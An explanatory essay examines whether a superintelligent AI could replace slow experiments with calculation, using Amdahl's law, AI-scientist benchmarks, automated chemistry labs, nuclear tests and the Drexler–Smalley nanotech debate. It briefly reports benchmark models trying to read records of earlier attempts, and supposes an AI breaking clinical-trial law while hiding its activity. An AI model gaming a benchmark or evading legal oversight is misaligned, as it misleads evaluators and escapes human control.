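Robotics is a case where all three conditions hold only approximately. Training a robot in the real world is slow and expensive, and a robot learning to walk falls often. Modern simulators can run thousands of virtual robots at once, faster than real time. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews what happens when researchers transfer skills learned in simulation to real machines.

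Four-legged robots trained in simulation have learned to walk reliably over difficult ground, and drones trained this way have beaten human champions in races. Robots have also learned in simulation to assemble parts and rearrange objects on a table.

But no simulator is perfect. Most treat a robot's limbs as rigid, whereas real limbs bend and vibrate. They use simplified rules for contact, although real materials deform when pressed and can switch between sticking and slipping. Simulators also often leave out the battery. A real battery's voltage drops when the robot makes a sudden effort, so a motor may be weaker than expected when it has to work hardest. Small errors in the calculation can also add up over a long task.

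Training makes these errors more serious because it rewards any behaviour that scores well in the simulator. A robot may learn a movement that works only because the simulator gets friction wrong, much as the search for carbon structures put all the atoms at the same point. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such behaviour can endanger the robot and people near it.

The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the world, and the performance gap is how much worse a robot does in the world than in the simulator. Nobody can remove the reality gap, but a robot can still do well in the world if its behaviour doesn't depend on the details that the simulator gets wrong.

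A common way to achieve this is domain randomisation. Researchers vary properties like friction and weight at random during training, so that the robot learns to cope with the whole range. If the real floor's friction falls within that range, nobody has to measure it exactly.

Training robots in varied simulations works less well for tasks like gripping, where success depends on precisely how two surfaces touch. Researchers also have to know which things to vary. A robot that has practised on a thousand kinds of floor may still fail when its joints wear out or heat up, if nobody thought to include wear and heat in the simulation. People are particularly hard to simulate, so simulators usually replace them with simple figures that move in fixed patterns.

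## How far thinking can reduce experiments

When a simulation leaves out something important, someone has to run a real experiment. That takes time, because thinking faster doesn't make bacteria divide or patients recover any faster. A superintelligence might therefore spend most of its time waiting for results, unless it could avoid experiments, shorten them or run many at once.

### Amdahl's law

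Soares and Yudkowsky accept that an AI would sometimes have to wait, and on the If Anyone Builds It website they compare research to shopping. Suppose a trip to the grocery store takes three hours, with two spent riding there and back on a horse and one spent picking things off the shelves. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 1.2 hours, making it 2.5 times faster. Even an infinitely fast car would leave the hour in the store, so the trip can never become more than three times faster.

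Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only part of a computer's work. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

For the shopping trip, *p* is 2/3 and *s* is 10, so *S* is 2.5. As *s* grows, *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which is 3 here.

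Faster thinking doesn't shorten the time that experiments take. Suppose a ten-year project consists of six years of thinking and four years of waiting for results. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need four years, so it would finish the project only 2.5 times faster.

But the formula treats the hour in the store as fixed, and a shopper who plans the meals beforehand can cut it to 20 minutes. If better thinking also cuts the total time spent on experiments by a factor of *r*, the limit becomes *r*/(1 − *p*). With an *r* of 10, the ten-year project takes about five months. Most disagreement about AI and experiments is about how large *r* could be.

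Soares and Yudkowsky imagine a civilisation of people like Steve Jobs, Marie Curie and John von Neumann, all running at 10,000 times human speed. A one-day experiment would feel to them like 27 years, so they would have a strong reason to look for a quicker one and plenty of time to find it. (Curie is an awkward example, though. She spent about four years, much of it on heavy physical work, getting a tenth of a gram of radium chloride out of tonnes of ore, and thinking faster would not have boiled the ore any sooner.)

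### Amodei's limits

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects *r* to be fairly modest at first. In a 2024 essay, he listed five factors besides intelligence that limit how quickly people make discoveries.

The speed of the outside world limits how far thinking can reduce experiments. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must run in sequence because each depends on the last result. Another limit is a lack of data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories, but accelerators have produced too little evidence to choose between them. Some systems are also so complex or chaotic that a much smarter agent could hardly predict them better than people do.

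Amodei's fourth factor is people. Clinical trials have to follow the law, and patients may refuse to take part. These constraints mostly limit an AI that respects them. An AI willing to break the law could skip the approval process, but it would still have to wait for biological processes, and it might lose time hiding what it was doing.

The last factor is physical law, which sets absolute limits, though current technology is often far from them. For example, erasing a bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, uses roughly 1.3 × 10⁻¹² joules for each basic calculation. If a calculation erases 16 bits, the chip uses nearly 30 million times the minimum energy.

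Amodei thinks intelligence would gradually find ways around the other limits, even if they never disappeared. In biology, he expects powerful AI to make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, about ten times the usual pace. He bases this partly on the history of the field, where a few general tools, such as gene editing, made much of the later progress possible.

Some readers objected that this estimate assumes AI will stay only somewhat more capable than the best humans. Amodei seems to imagine perhaps a million AIs, each a bit smarter than the smartest people and up to 100 times faster, and to assume this won't change for five to ten years. He does expect AI to help build better AI, but he thinks extra intelligence would achieve less and less once the other factors were limiting progress.

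The critics doubt that anyone could be confident of that, since the AIs would put more thought into each obstacle than humanity has put into any subject. They also wonder why the powerful new tools should be limited to biology. One suggests that even ordinary robots with human-like hands could speed up experiments at least tenfold.

The critics are right that being smarter is different from being faster. Speed changes *s* in the formula, but a smarter AI might also choose better experiments, which changes *r*. But nobody can rule out an undiscovered shortcut to anything, so failing to rule one out is only weak evidence that it exists. It is more useful to examine particular ways of saving time and what each one requires.

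### Quicker tests

The easiest way to avoid an experiment is to find the answer in existing data, which takes only computing. This fails when several theories fit the data equally well, as with the falling apple. The AI then needs a new observation, though it may be a quick one.

Soares and Yudkowsky point out that a civilisation with satellites could have tested general relativity in less than a day, without waiting for an eclipse, by comparing clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground. Clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second per day, which atomic clocks can easily measure. But in 1915 nobody had atomic clocks or rockets that could reach orbit. Building them would have taken much longer than waiting for the eclipse, so this test would have saved time only if they had already been built for other reasons.

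A quick test may also measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Some drugs reduced the irregular beats, which doctors could check with a heart monitor within days. But when a large American trial followed patients long enough to count deaths, more than twice as many people died on two of these drugs as on a placebo. Researchers usually have to run the slow test at least once to find out whether a quick one is a good substitute.

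### Many tests at once

An AI could also run many rough tests in parallel. If their errors are random and independent, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so averaging 100 rough tests gives a result ten times as precise as a single test.

Molecule.one, a Polish company, has a laboratory designed for an AI to run, in which robots carry out chemical reactions on a tiny scale. According to Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025), the laboratory was running 12,000 reactions a week by October 2025. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Molecule.one's AI, Maria, used the laboratory to improve a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen. According to OpenAI, such bonds are common in medicines, but the reaction works badly for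 some types of molecule.

GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant. The laboratory ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Because reactions on this scale can give misleading yields, chemists used the results to choose 14 reactions to repeat by hand in larger quantities, which is slower but more reliable. The yield improved in eleven of them and more than doubled in eight of those.

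Parallel tests don't correct an error they all share. If every thermometer in the laboratory reads two degrees too high, the average of a thousand readings is also two degrees too high.

When each step depends on the one before, trying every combination at once takes far more reactions than working through the steps in order. Suppose a recipe has six steps with ten options each, and a chemist can't tell which option suits a step until the previous step is right. Working in order takes six rounds of ten reactions, or 60 in total, while trying every combination takes a million. At 12,000 reactions a week, Molecule.one's laboratory would need more than a year and a half to run them all, so the six rounds would be much quicker.

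### Several questions in one test

Soares and Yudkowsky also suggest combining many questions in one complicated experiment and letting the AI untangle the results. This makes sense if thinking is fast and experiments are slow.

Suppose one of 1,000 bottles of wine is contaminated and the test takes a month. Testing the bottles one after another could take 83 years, and testing them separately but all at once would take 1,000 test kits. A tester can find the bad bottle in a month with ten kits by numbering the bottles in binary, which takes ten digits, and assigning a glass to each digit. The tester puts a drop from each bottle into the glasses for the digits that are 1 in its number, then tests all ten glasses at once. The contaminated glasses show which digits of the bad bottle's number are 1, and the rest are 0.

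This saves many tests, but only if the assumptions are right. If bottles 1 and 2 are both contaminated, the pattern points to bottle 3, and the experimenter throws away a good bottle. The method also fails if mixing makes the contamination too weak to detect, or if one wine contains something that destroys it. An experimenter can guard against each of these problems with more glasses or further tests, but only if they think of it first.

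Space probes show what people do when experiments are expensive. Soares and Yudkowsky contrast them with software, which engineers constantly change and retest. Engineers can't do that with a probe on another planet, so they put much more thought into its design, pack in as many experiments as they can and include general-purpose equipment they can control from Earth.

Planning experiments in advance works well when the designers have guessed roughly what they will find. In 1976 the two Viking landers tested the soil of Mars for life. One experiment gave a positive result, but another instrument heated the soil and found no convincing sign of the carbon compounds that life would need. The next clue did not come until 2008, when the Phoenix lander found perchlorate in the soil. This salt, which nobody had planned for, can destroy carbon compounds when heated, so it might have spoiled the Viking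 test.

### Building faster instruments

An AI could also change the equipment. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, it might order one bacterium with the genes to make all of them. Or it might design a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that the AI could direct experiments without waiting for people to carry out its instructions.

If this worked, it would save far more time than any single clever test, because it would speed up every later experiment. But cells are so complicated that the AI would probably need experiments to get the bacterium working in the first place. Engineers spent years getting yeast to make the starting material for a single malaria drug. Even a finished bacterium would take minutes to make a protein after receiving its instructions, which is a long time for something that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person.

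### When the process itself is slow

Research on ageing is harder to speed up because people age over decades. Researchers can study animals with shorter lives, but a mouse still lives for two or three years, and a drug that helps mice may not help people.

A large trial can save some of the time. Roughly 5% of 80-year-olds die each year. Suppose a drug reduces this to 4%. If 8,000 of them take it for a year and another 8,000 take a placebo, about 320 people in the first group and 400 in the second would probably die. If the drug had no effect, a difference that large would happen by chance in only about one in 400 such trials. Researchers could find out in a year whether the drug works, instead of following the participants for the rest of their lives.

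But that trial would miss a drug that works only if people start taking it at 30. Researchers could look for early signs, such as chemical marks on DNA that change with age, and see within months whether the drug affected them. They still wouldn't know whether people with younger-looking marks lived longer, which is the same problem as with the heart drugs. A superintelligence might understand ageing well enough to predict the answer, but it would rely on its theory for the part nobody had observed.

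### The Human Genome Project

Soares and Yudkowsky cite the Human Genome Project, which sequenced nearly all human DNA, as an example of people finding ways around delays. They say planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. By their account, most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with better methods and equipment.

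The Human Genome Project finished in 13 years rather than 15, a speed-up of only about 1.15 times. The project did accelerate, but earlier than claimed. It announced a draft covering about 90% of the genome in June 2000, almost three years before it finished in April 2003, and it had done most of the work on that draft in little more than a year.

Sequencing the human genome became faster partly because of faster machines and partly because computers did more of the work. Celera, a private competitor founded in 1998, cut the whole genome into random fragments, read them and used computers to fit the overlapping pieces together. Cheap calculation thus replaced much of the slow, expensive laboratory work of finding where each fragment belonged, although Celera also used the public project's data.

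The same project also shows where calculation stops helping. About 8% of the genome was still missing in 2003, mostly long stretches of similar passages repeated many times. The machines of the time read fewer than a thousand letters at once. Fragments from different copies of a passage looked the same, so many arrangements fitted the data. Researchers published the complete sequence only in 2022, after new instruments could read much longer fragments.

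These new instruments support Soares and Yudkowsky's broader point, since laboratories can now read a person's genome in about a day. But sequencing is unusually easy to speed up, because researchers can split the work into millions of separate pieces and don't have to wait for anything to grow or get ill. Finding out what the genes do has taken much longer.

### Finding the laws of invented worlds

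Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems choose experiments. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, built an AI scientist named Albert and gave it worlds with made-up laws to investigate. The agency wanted to test the common criticism that language models can only rework rules they have already seen (*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, 2026).

The five worlds were loosely based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and the study of cause and effect. Each had about five hidden rules, which made familiar experiments turn out differently than on Earth. Albert could use three to six simulated instruments in each world.

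Albert divided the work between several copies of a language model. One copy made some basic observations, then another proposed hypotheses and experiments to test them. A third chose the most useful experiment, and a fourth carried it out. They repeated this until the third copy judged that they had found all the rules, or for at most 24 hours.

In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every rule in the cause-and-effect world, where GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics world, and each of those worlds had rules that no model found. Scores had risen considerably in the previous six months, and stronger models have come out since.

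This is good evidence against the criticism, because the models could not have looked up rules that contradicted what they knew. But the scoring was generous. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. They gave no credit for partly correct rules, but they also took nothing off for false ones. A model that found three rules and proposed two false ones could score the same as one that found three and stopped. A scientist who couldn't tell which of the five rules were true would need more experiments.

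Some models also tried to read the records of earlier attempts. This spoiled the comparison, so Rowstron and Chadha blocked access to the records, although reusing old data makes sense when new experiments take effort. They also worry that if AI models helped to design the worlds, the worlds might suit AI models too well. Simulated instruments give results almost immediately, so the benchmark measures how well an AI uses experiments but not how long it would have to wait for real results.

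### Counting experiments

ARIA's other test measured how many experiments each model used. Each model had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material. Each experiment gave slightly inaccurate readings of the material's hardness, conductivity, and resistance to heat and corrosion. Every experiment after the first 15 lowered the score.

Trying the ingredients one at a time would take at least 40 experiments. When Rowstron and Chadha let the models write their own programs, GPT-5.4 used about 35 on average, so it must have learned about several ingredients at once. When it could also keep general advice from its earlier attempts, such as repeating a promising measurement, the average fell to about 22.5.

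Gemini 3.1 used about 159 experiments and found better materials on average. It often wrote large programs to build statistical models and search enormous numbers of possible mixtures, but many of these programs ran out of time or memory. In this case, more calculation came with more experiments rather than fewer.

The inaccurate readings also limit how many experiments thinking can replace. If an AI tests a hundred mixtures and picks the one with the best reading, it will often pick one that measurement error made look better than it is. The easiest way to check is to test that mixture again.

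### A month in a chemistry laboratory

In October 2026 Google DeepMind and Molecule.one combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon with Maria and asked the system to choose its own research topic for experiments with real chemicals. They gave it only general guidance, such as to look for valuable new reagents and to do everything in one container to save money. In a robot laboratory at Berkeley three years earlier, people had still chosen the materials for the AI to make.

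The project began on October 2, according to *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Within three days the system had an idea and a detailed plan for removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that the parts on either side would join through a carbon–carbon bond, a structure common in medicines. On October 12, Maria planned 384 reactions in half an hour. Chemists adjusted the plan, the robots started two days later, and Maria finished analysing the results six days after that.

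Most of the 384 reactions failed. The chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients used in nearly all of them were incompatible. Neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed this beforehand. But one reaction that avoided the combination had worked. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the chemists and the AI then replaced the problem ingredient, changed some other conditions and ran 96 more reactions, of which 37 worked. In the final round, six of seven reactions worked.

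Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports a total time of 31 days. According to Inc. Russia, the team made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The method uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative. The AI chose the topic itself and made a real discovery, although people corrected it at an important point.

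Amdahl's law shows how little a faster AI would have helped. Coming up with the idea took up to three days, and planning the first round took half an hour. If the AI had done both instantly, the project would have taken about 28 days instead of 31, a speedup of only 1.1 times.

A smarter AI could have spotted the incompatible ingredients and used the eight days between planning the 384 reactions and finishing the analysis for reactions with a much better chance of working. The researchers think more computing would fix some of the system's mistakes, which also included misreading papers it cited. But even an AI that made no such mistakes would have had to run some reactions to show that the method worked for many different starting compounds.

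The length of each round also matters. Stan Jastrzębski, one of the company's founders, thinks that an AI that could run ten thousand rounds of experiments by itself might produce a kind of science alien to humans. At eight days a round, this would take about 219 years if each round depended on the last. To finish in a year, the laboratory would have to plan, run and analyse a round every 53 minutes, and many chemical reactions alone take longer than that. An AI could run thousands of separate projects in parallel, but that would not let any one of them get through more rounds in the same time.

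### Growing backlogs

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should pile up. Testing would then limit the speed of research, as expected from Amdahl's law. But testing can speed up even while the backlog grows. A scientist who used to have 10 ideas a month and test 8 might now have 30 and test 16. The backlog would grow by 14 ideas a month instead of 2, even though the scientist was testing twice as many. Some of the ideas in the backlog might also not be worth testing.

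## Whether an untested design can work the first time

A designer who can't wait for a test can build the machine without one and trust the calculations, as engineers routinely do with bridges. Nuclear weapons are a more useful example for judging when this is safe, because one programme produced several designs and its designers had to decide how far to trust their calculations for each.

### The two bombs of 1945

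The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, produced two designs. One fired a piece of uranium at another piece, like a gun. The other, called implosion, used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The United States dropped the gun-type bomb on Hiroshima without having set one off before. It tested the implosion design in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test of July 1945, before using it against Nagasaki.

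*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) is a history of Trinity from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed both bombs. It explains that the laboratory had rigorously tested every component of the gun-type bomb and had measured how the uranium behaved when it came close to a chain reaction. The only thing the laboratory had not tested was whether the parts would work together, and they interacted in a simple way.

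Implosion needed much more to go right at once. Dozens of detonators had to fire together, and large blocks of explosive had to push evenly on the plutonium. *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021) describes how the calculations became too laborious to do by hand, so the laboratory ordered punched-card machines from IBM. Even after hundreds of implosion experiments, most of the scientists would not send the bomb into combat untested. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, wrote of an "enormous step" from the experiments and theory to a practical weapon.

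Confidence was one consideration, and supply was another. The project expected to have enough plutonium for several bombs by that summer but enough uranium for only one, so a full test would have used up the uranium. Bainbridge also pointed out that a dud over enemy territory would spoil the surprise and might give the enemy the plutonium.

The laboratory had originally planned a plutonium gun as well. In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's measurements suggested that the plutonium would start its chain reaction too early, before the bomb's parts had come together, and by July he had confirmed it. The gun was still the simple, dependable design, but it relied on a property of plutonium that nobody had measured until then, so more careful thought about the gun would not have revealed the problem.

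Tests can mislead people too. Two days before Trinity, the laboratory set off a copy of the implosion bomb without its plutonium, and the first results suggested that the real one would fail. Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, rechecked the data within hours and concluded that the bomb would most likely work, which it did. Engineers solved another problem without any theory. The plutonium core had swollen slightly in the heat and got stuck when they tried to slide it into the bomb, so they let it cool for a few minutes and it went in.

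In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists had to rule this out by calculation before they tested a bomb. Hans Bethe, and later Emil Konopinski, showed that it couldn't happen, because the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction produced it.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that the planners expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. Fallout made people on nearby islands seriously ill, and the authorities evacuated 236 of them. It also contaminated the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

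Castle Bravo "worked the first time" only in the sense that it exploded, because nobody had correctly calculated what it would do. Another bomb in the same series fizzled.

Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) repeats a version of the usual explanation, that the designers underestimated part of the fuel. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, forms of the element with different weights. In most versions, the designers wrongly assumed that the heavier one would do almost nothing, and this one error ruined their calculation.

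But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say the story is false. They work at Los Alamos, where the mistake was made. When the laboratory simulated the explosion with modern computer codes, it found that the heavier isotope had added little to it. Colleagues at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results with their own codes. Scientists did know little about the heavier isotope at the time. Their estimate of how readily it took part in one important reaction rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

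Bates and Chadwick can only guess at the real cause. It may have been the equations that describe how materials behave under extreme pressure. Their detailed calculations are in an internal report, so outsiders can't check them. The test showed that there was a large error, but even after 70 years, and with vastly better computers, the experts don't know which part of the original calculation was wrong.

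### Codes in place of tests

The United States has carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, according to Brookings, but has observed a testing moratorium since 1992. It now relies on simulations to judge whether its warheads still work. *Quarterly Highlights* (2025), published by NNSA, the agency responsible for the warheads, lists design, certification and production among the tasks that the simulation codes support.

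This is probably the most impressive case of simulation replacing experiment, but it depended on a thousand earlier experiments. Scientists can check a simulation code against the results of old tests, then use it on warheads that closely resemble the tested ones. For example, they can work out whether the aging of a part matters. A completely new kind of weapon would differ much more from anything that has been tested.

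The codes also need new data. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's National Ignition Facility, lasers squeeze tiny capsules of fuel until their atoms fuse. The laboratory's *Ignition Codes* (2025) explains that researchers simulate an experiment in advance, predict the instrument readings, and then compare them with the actual readings. The results have sometimes fallen short of the predictions. The laboratory had hoped, partly because its simulations were favourable, that by 2012 a capsule would release more fusion energy than the lasers put in, but this did not happen until December 2022.

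In October 2025 President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing. The government has not yet made clear whether this will include nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) opposed full tests because other countries would then test too and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. Their argument makes sense only if explosions still provide information that those countries can't get from computers.

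### Margins and uncertainty

The weapons laboratories express how far to trust an untested design by dividing its margin *M*, the amount by which it should exceed what it needs, by the uncertainty *U* in the calculation. Suppose a bridge has to carry 100 tonnes, and an engineer calculates that it will carry 300, give or take 50. The margin is 200, so *M*/*U* is 4, and people can drive across without a trial. If the engineer had calculated 120 tonnes, give or take 50, the ratio would be 0.4, and somebody should test the bridge first.

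The uranium gun-type bomb had a high ratio of margin to uncertainty. Its physics was known, it did not have to be precise to work, and few of its parts affected one another in ways that nobody had measured. The implosion bomb was worse on all three counts. The plutonium gun turned out to have a negative margin, so it would not have worked.

A ratio like this is only as reliable as the estimate of *U*, which should include errors from effects that nobody has thought of. The designers of Castle Bravo presumably had some idea of how far off their prediction might be, but the actual error was larger. A superintelligence would have the same difficulty, though it might think of more effects.

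It could also raise the ratio without knowing anything new. An engineer who doesn't know exactly how strong some steel is can simply use more of it. A machine that has to work the first time will therefore tend to be clumsier than the best possible one. An AI with a choice of designs could overbuild in this way, but not if the only design that does the job has to be delicate.

### The GPS clock

Another option is to build something that works whichever theory is right. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that an AI could take its ten best guesses about an unknown fact, design a device that works under all of them, and skip the tests. Their example, on the If Anyone Builds It website, is GPS. They say its satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

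*Initial Results of the NAVSTAR GPS NTS 2 Satellite* (Easton, Buisson and McCaskill, 1978) is the original report on the satellite that carried the first caesium atomic clocks into orbit. The satellite had two such clocks, but nothing in the report suggests that they were set according to different theories. Engineers switched one on in July 1977 and let it run without correcting for relativity. Einstein's theory predicted that it would gain 445.0 parts in a trillion compared with clocks on the ground, and they measured 443.1. After 25 days they cancelled the gain with a frequency synthesizer, an electronic device that shifts a signal's frequency.

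According to an account quoted in *GPS and relativity*, some of the people involved doubted that the effect was real, so the designers included the synthesizer and planned to turn it on only if the clock gained time as predicted.

The synthesizer saved time by letting the engineers launch the satellite before the argument was over. If they had guessed wrong, they could have flipped a switch instead of losing the satellite. But the synthesizer didn't replace the experiment. The engineers ran it in orbit and then chose the setting that matched the result.

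Hedging was easy here because only one effect was in doubt and everyone knew what it would look like. With ten independent yes-or-no questions, a device would have to work in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different situations. Designers also can't build in a switch for a problem they haven't foreseen. A synthesizer wouldn't have helped, for example, if radiation in orbit had damaged the clock.

### Drexler's molecular factories

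The untested design that people discuss most in arguments about AI risk is a molecular machine. The idea comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", tiny devices that would position reactive molecules precisely so that they join in exactly the right way. Assemblers could build almost anything out of individual molecules, including more assemblers.

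Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought an assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom, was physically impossible. He argued in 2001 that it would have to hold several atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

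The chemistry magazine C&EN published four letters between Drexler and Smalley, with an introduction by its editor, as Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that none of his designs had such fingers. An assembler would bring whole molecules together, and the atoms inside them would stay attached to their neighbours without being held. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

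Smalley accepted the comparison and used it against Drexler. He argued that if assemblers work like enzymes, they need water and can't make anything that water would spoil. Living things make wood and bone but not steel or silicon crystals. If assemblers work without water, they need chemistry that nobody has discovered, and Smalley asked Drexler to describe it.

Drexler then explained that his factories would contain no enzymes and would be more like ordinary factories, with computers, conveyors and positioning arms. In a liquid, molecules collide at random, which causes unwanted reactions. A machine could prevent most of these by keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react. Drexler calculated that, for suitably chosen molecules, it could carry out about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer flips a switch.

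Smalley objected that a reaction involves many atoms moving in many directions at once, and that an arm that simply pushes two molecules together controls only a few of those movements, so the molecules will usually react in the wrong way. Drexler had said that a designer could then choose different conditions or a different product, but Smalley expected the list of combinations that worked to be "very, very short".

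Neither Drexler nor Smalley won outright. Smalley was wrong that enzymes must be surrounded by water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some keep working in other liquids with only a trace of water. His original objection about fingers also didn't apply to Drexler's designs. Smalley did agree that assemblers could use something like enzymes, and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, counts this as a concession. But Smalley agreed only in order to argue that such assemblers would be very limited.

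Drexler had calculations but no working example. The closest was an experiment from the same year, in which researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another back. The experiment shows that mechanical force can make and break chosen bonds, but it was far from demonstrating a factory.

In the letters, Drexler expected the factory to take a long engineering effort in several stages. He never said that anybody could build it in one go. People would first make simple molecular machines in liquids, then use those to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then use that control to build better machines. Each stage would provide the tools and experience for the next.

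### Diamondoid bacteria

Yudkowsky's version has fewer stages and takes much less time. In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, a superintelligence designs proteins that assemble themselves into a very small factory. The factory builds "diamondoid bacteria", self-copying machines made of a diamond-like material, which eventually kill everybody. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and thinks it would probably come up with something better.

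titotal, the computational physicist who criticised the claim about the falling apple, works on simulations at this scale. titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) examines how far scientists had got with building diamond-like structures by positioning molecules. titotal also consulted Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about the experiments. The research had produced many calculations and very few results in the laboratory. titotal thinks that machine learning would speed it up, but that an AI would be unlikely to invent the technology in a short time.

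(The name has caused some trouble of its own. In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal traces it to a Twitter post of September 2021 and suspects that Yudkowsky made it up to be vivid. The machines would not be bacteria in any biological sense.)

On the LessWrong copy of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal answers a critic who complained that the evidence had almost nothing to do with the disagreement, because slow human progress is little evidence of how quickly a superintelligence could do the same work. titotal replied that the post was about one proposed weapon and was never meant to refute AI risk as a whole. For that weapon, it surely matters what the technology is, what has gone wrong so far and why.

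Others point out that Yudkowsky offered the scenario only as a lower bound, so an AI that couldn't build these machines would do something else. That may be true, but a lower bound is useful only if it is achievable, so anyone who makes this argument can't also count the scenario as evidence of what an AI could do.

Some readers suggested combining the two approaches. An AI could start with the molecular machines in living cells, which already work in water, and add harder materials where they helped. *Grey goo is unlikely* gives reasons to doubt that the additions would help. It goes through the supposed advantages of tiny self-copying machines over cells and describes a physical problem with each. For instance, a machine that melts its building material, as a 3D printer does, can't keep one part hot and the next part cool at such a small scale. A machine made of a rare element would run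 out of it, and even algae often stop growing for lack of iron.

### Whether the chemistry can be calculated

All of them agree that molecular machines can exist, because cells contain them. They disagree about whether anyone could calculate the chemistry of a new kind of machine well enough to build it without trial and error.

An exact calculation is out of reach for all but small groups of atoms, so chemists use approximations. What matters is how large their errors are. A reaction has an energy barrier, and the higher the barrier, the slower the reaction. If an unwanted reaction has a barrier that is higher than the intended one's by Δ*E*, it will be slower by a factor of roughly

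*e*^(Δ*E*/*RT*),

where *R* is a constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature *RT* is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole, the unit chemists often use for such energies.

Suppose a calculation puts the barrier for the unwanted reaction 5 units higher than the barrier for the wanted one. The unwanted reaction should then be about 4,600 times slower. But common methods can be wrong by several units. If this one overestimates the difference by 5, the two reactions are equally fast, and the machine makes the wrong product half the time.

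Suppose the difference is 20 units. Even if the calculation is wrong by 5 in the bad direction, the unwanted reaction is still almost 100 billion times slower. A designer who used only reactions like this could tolerate a fairly poor calculation, just as the bridge with plenty of spare strength could. This is the best argument for Drexler and Yudkowsky's view. A superintelligence would only have to find enough reactions with wide margins to build what it wanted, without calculating all of chemistry accurately.

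Smalley gave his short list in direct reply to this, since he doubted there were enough. Nobody has settled the matter, and doing so would take a great many calculations and experiments. The formula also compares only the reactions somebody has thought to include. If a third reaction with a lower barrier is missing from the comparison, the machine will carry out that one, however accurate the other figures are.

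A superintelligence would presumably be better than people at listing possible reactions, and might find better approximations. But it would need measurements to check them against, and there are hardly any for diamond-like machines.

### What protein design shows

People can now design proteins by computer because they have plenty of protein measurements to work from. Proteins also come first in Yudkowsky's scenario, so the success rate of designed proteins is better evidence than anything about diamond.

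The usual task is to design a new protein that sticks to a target protein, as many medicines do. A program proposes shapes that would fit the target, and then a chain of amino acids that should fold into each shape. Another program, similar to AlphaFold, predicts whether the chain would fold into that shape and stick to the target. Researchers then discard most of the designs and have a laboratory make and test the rest.

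In 2022, a leading group at the University of Washington had to test tens of thousands of designs for a typical target, and fewer than 1% worked. In 2023, the group tested 95 designs from its RFdiffusion program for each of five targets, and about 19% worked. For BindCraft, a program described in *Nature* in 2025, the success rate ranged from 10% to 100%, depending on the target.

Antibodies are harder to design because they bind their targets with floppy loops whose shape is difficult to predict. In mid-2025, Chai Discovery reported that about 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model worked, compared with less than 0.1% for earlier methods. The company tested at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets, and half of the targets had at least one design that worked.

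(These figures are not strictly comparable. The groups chose different targets and had different standards for what counts as sticking.)

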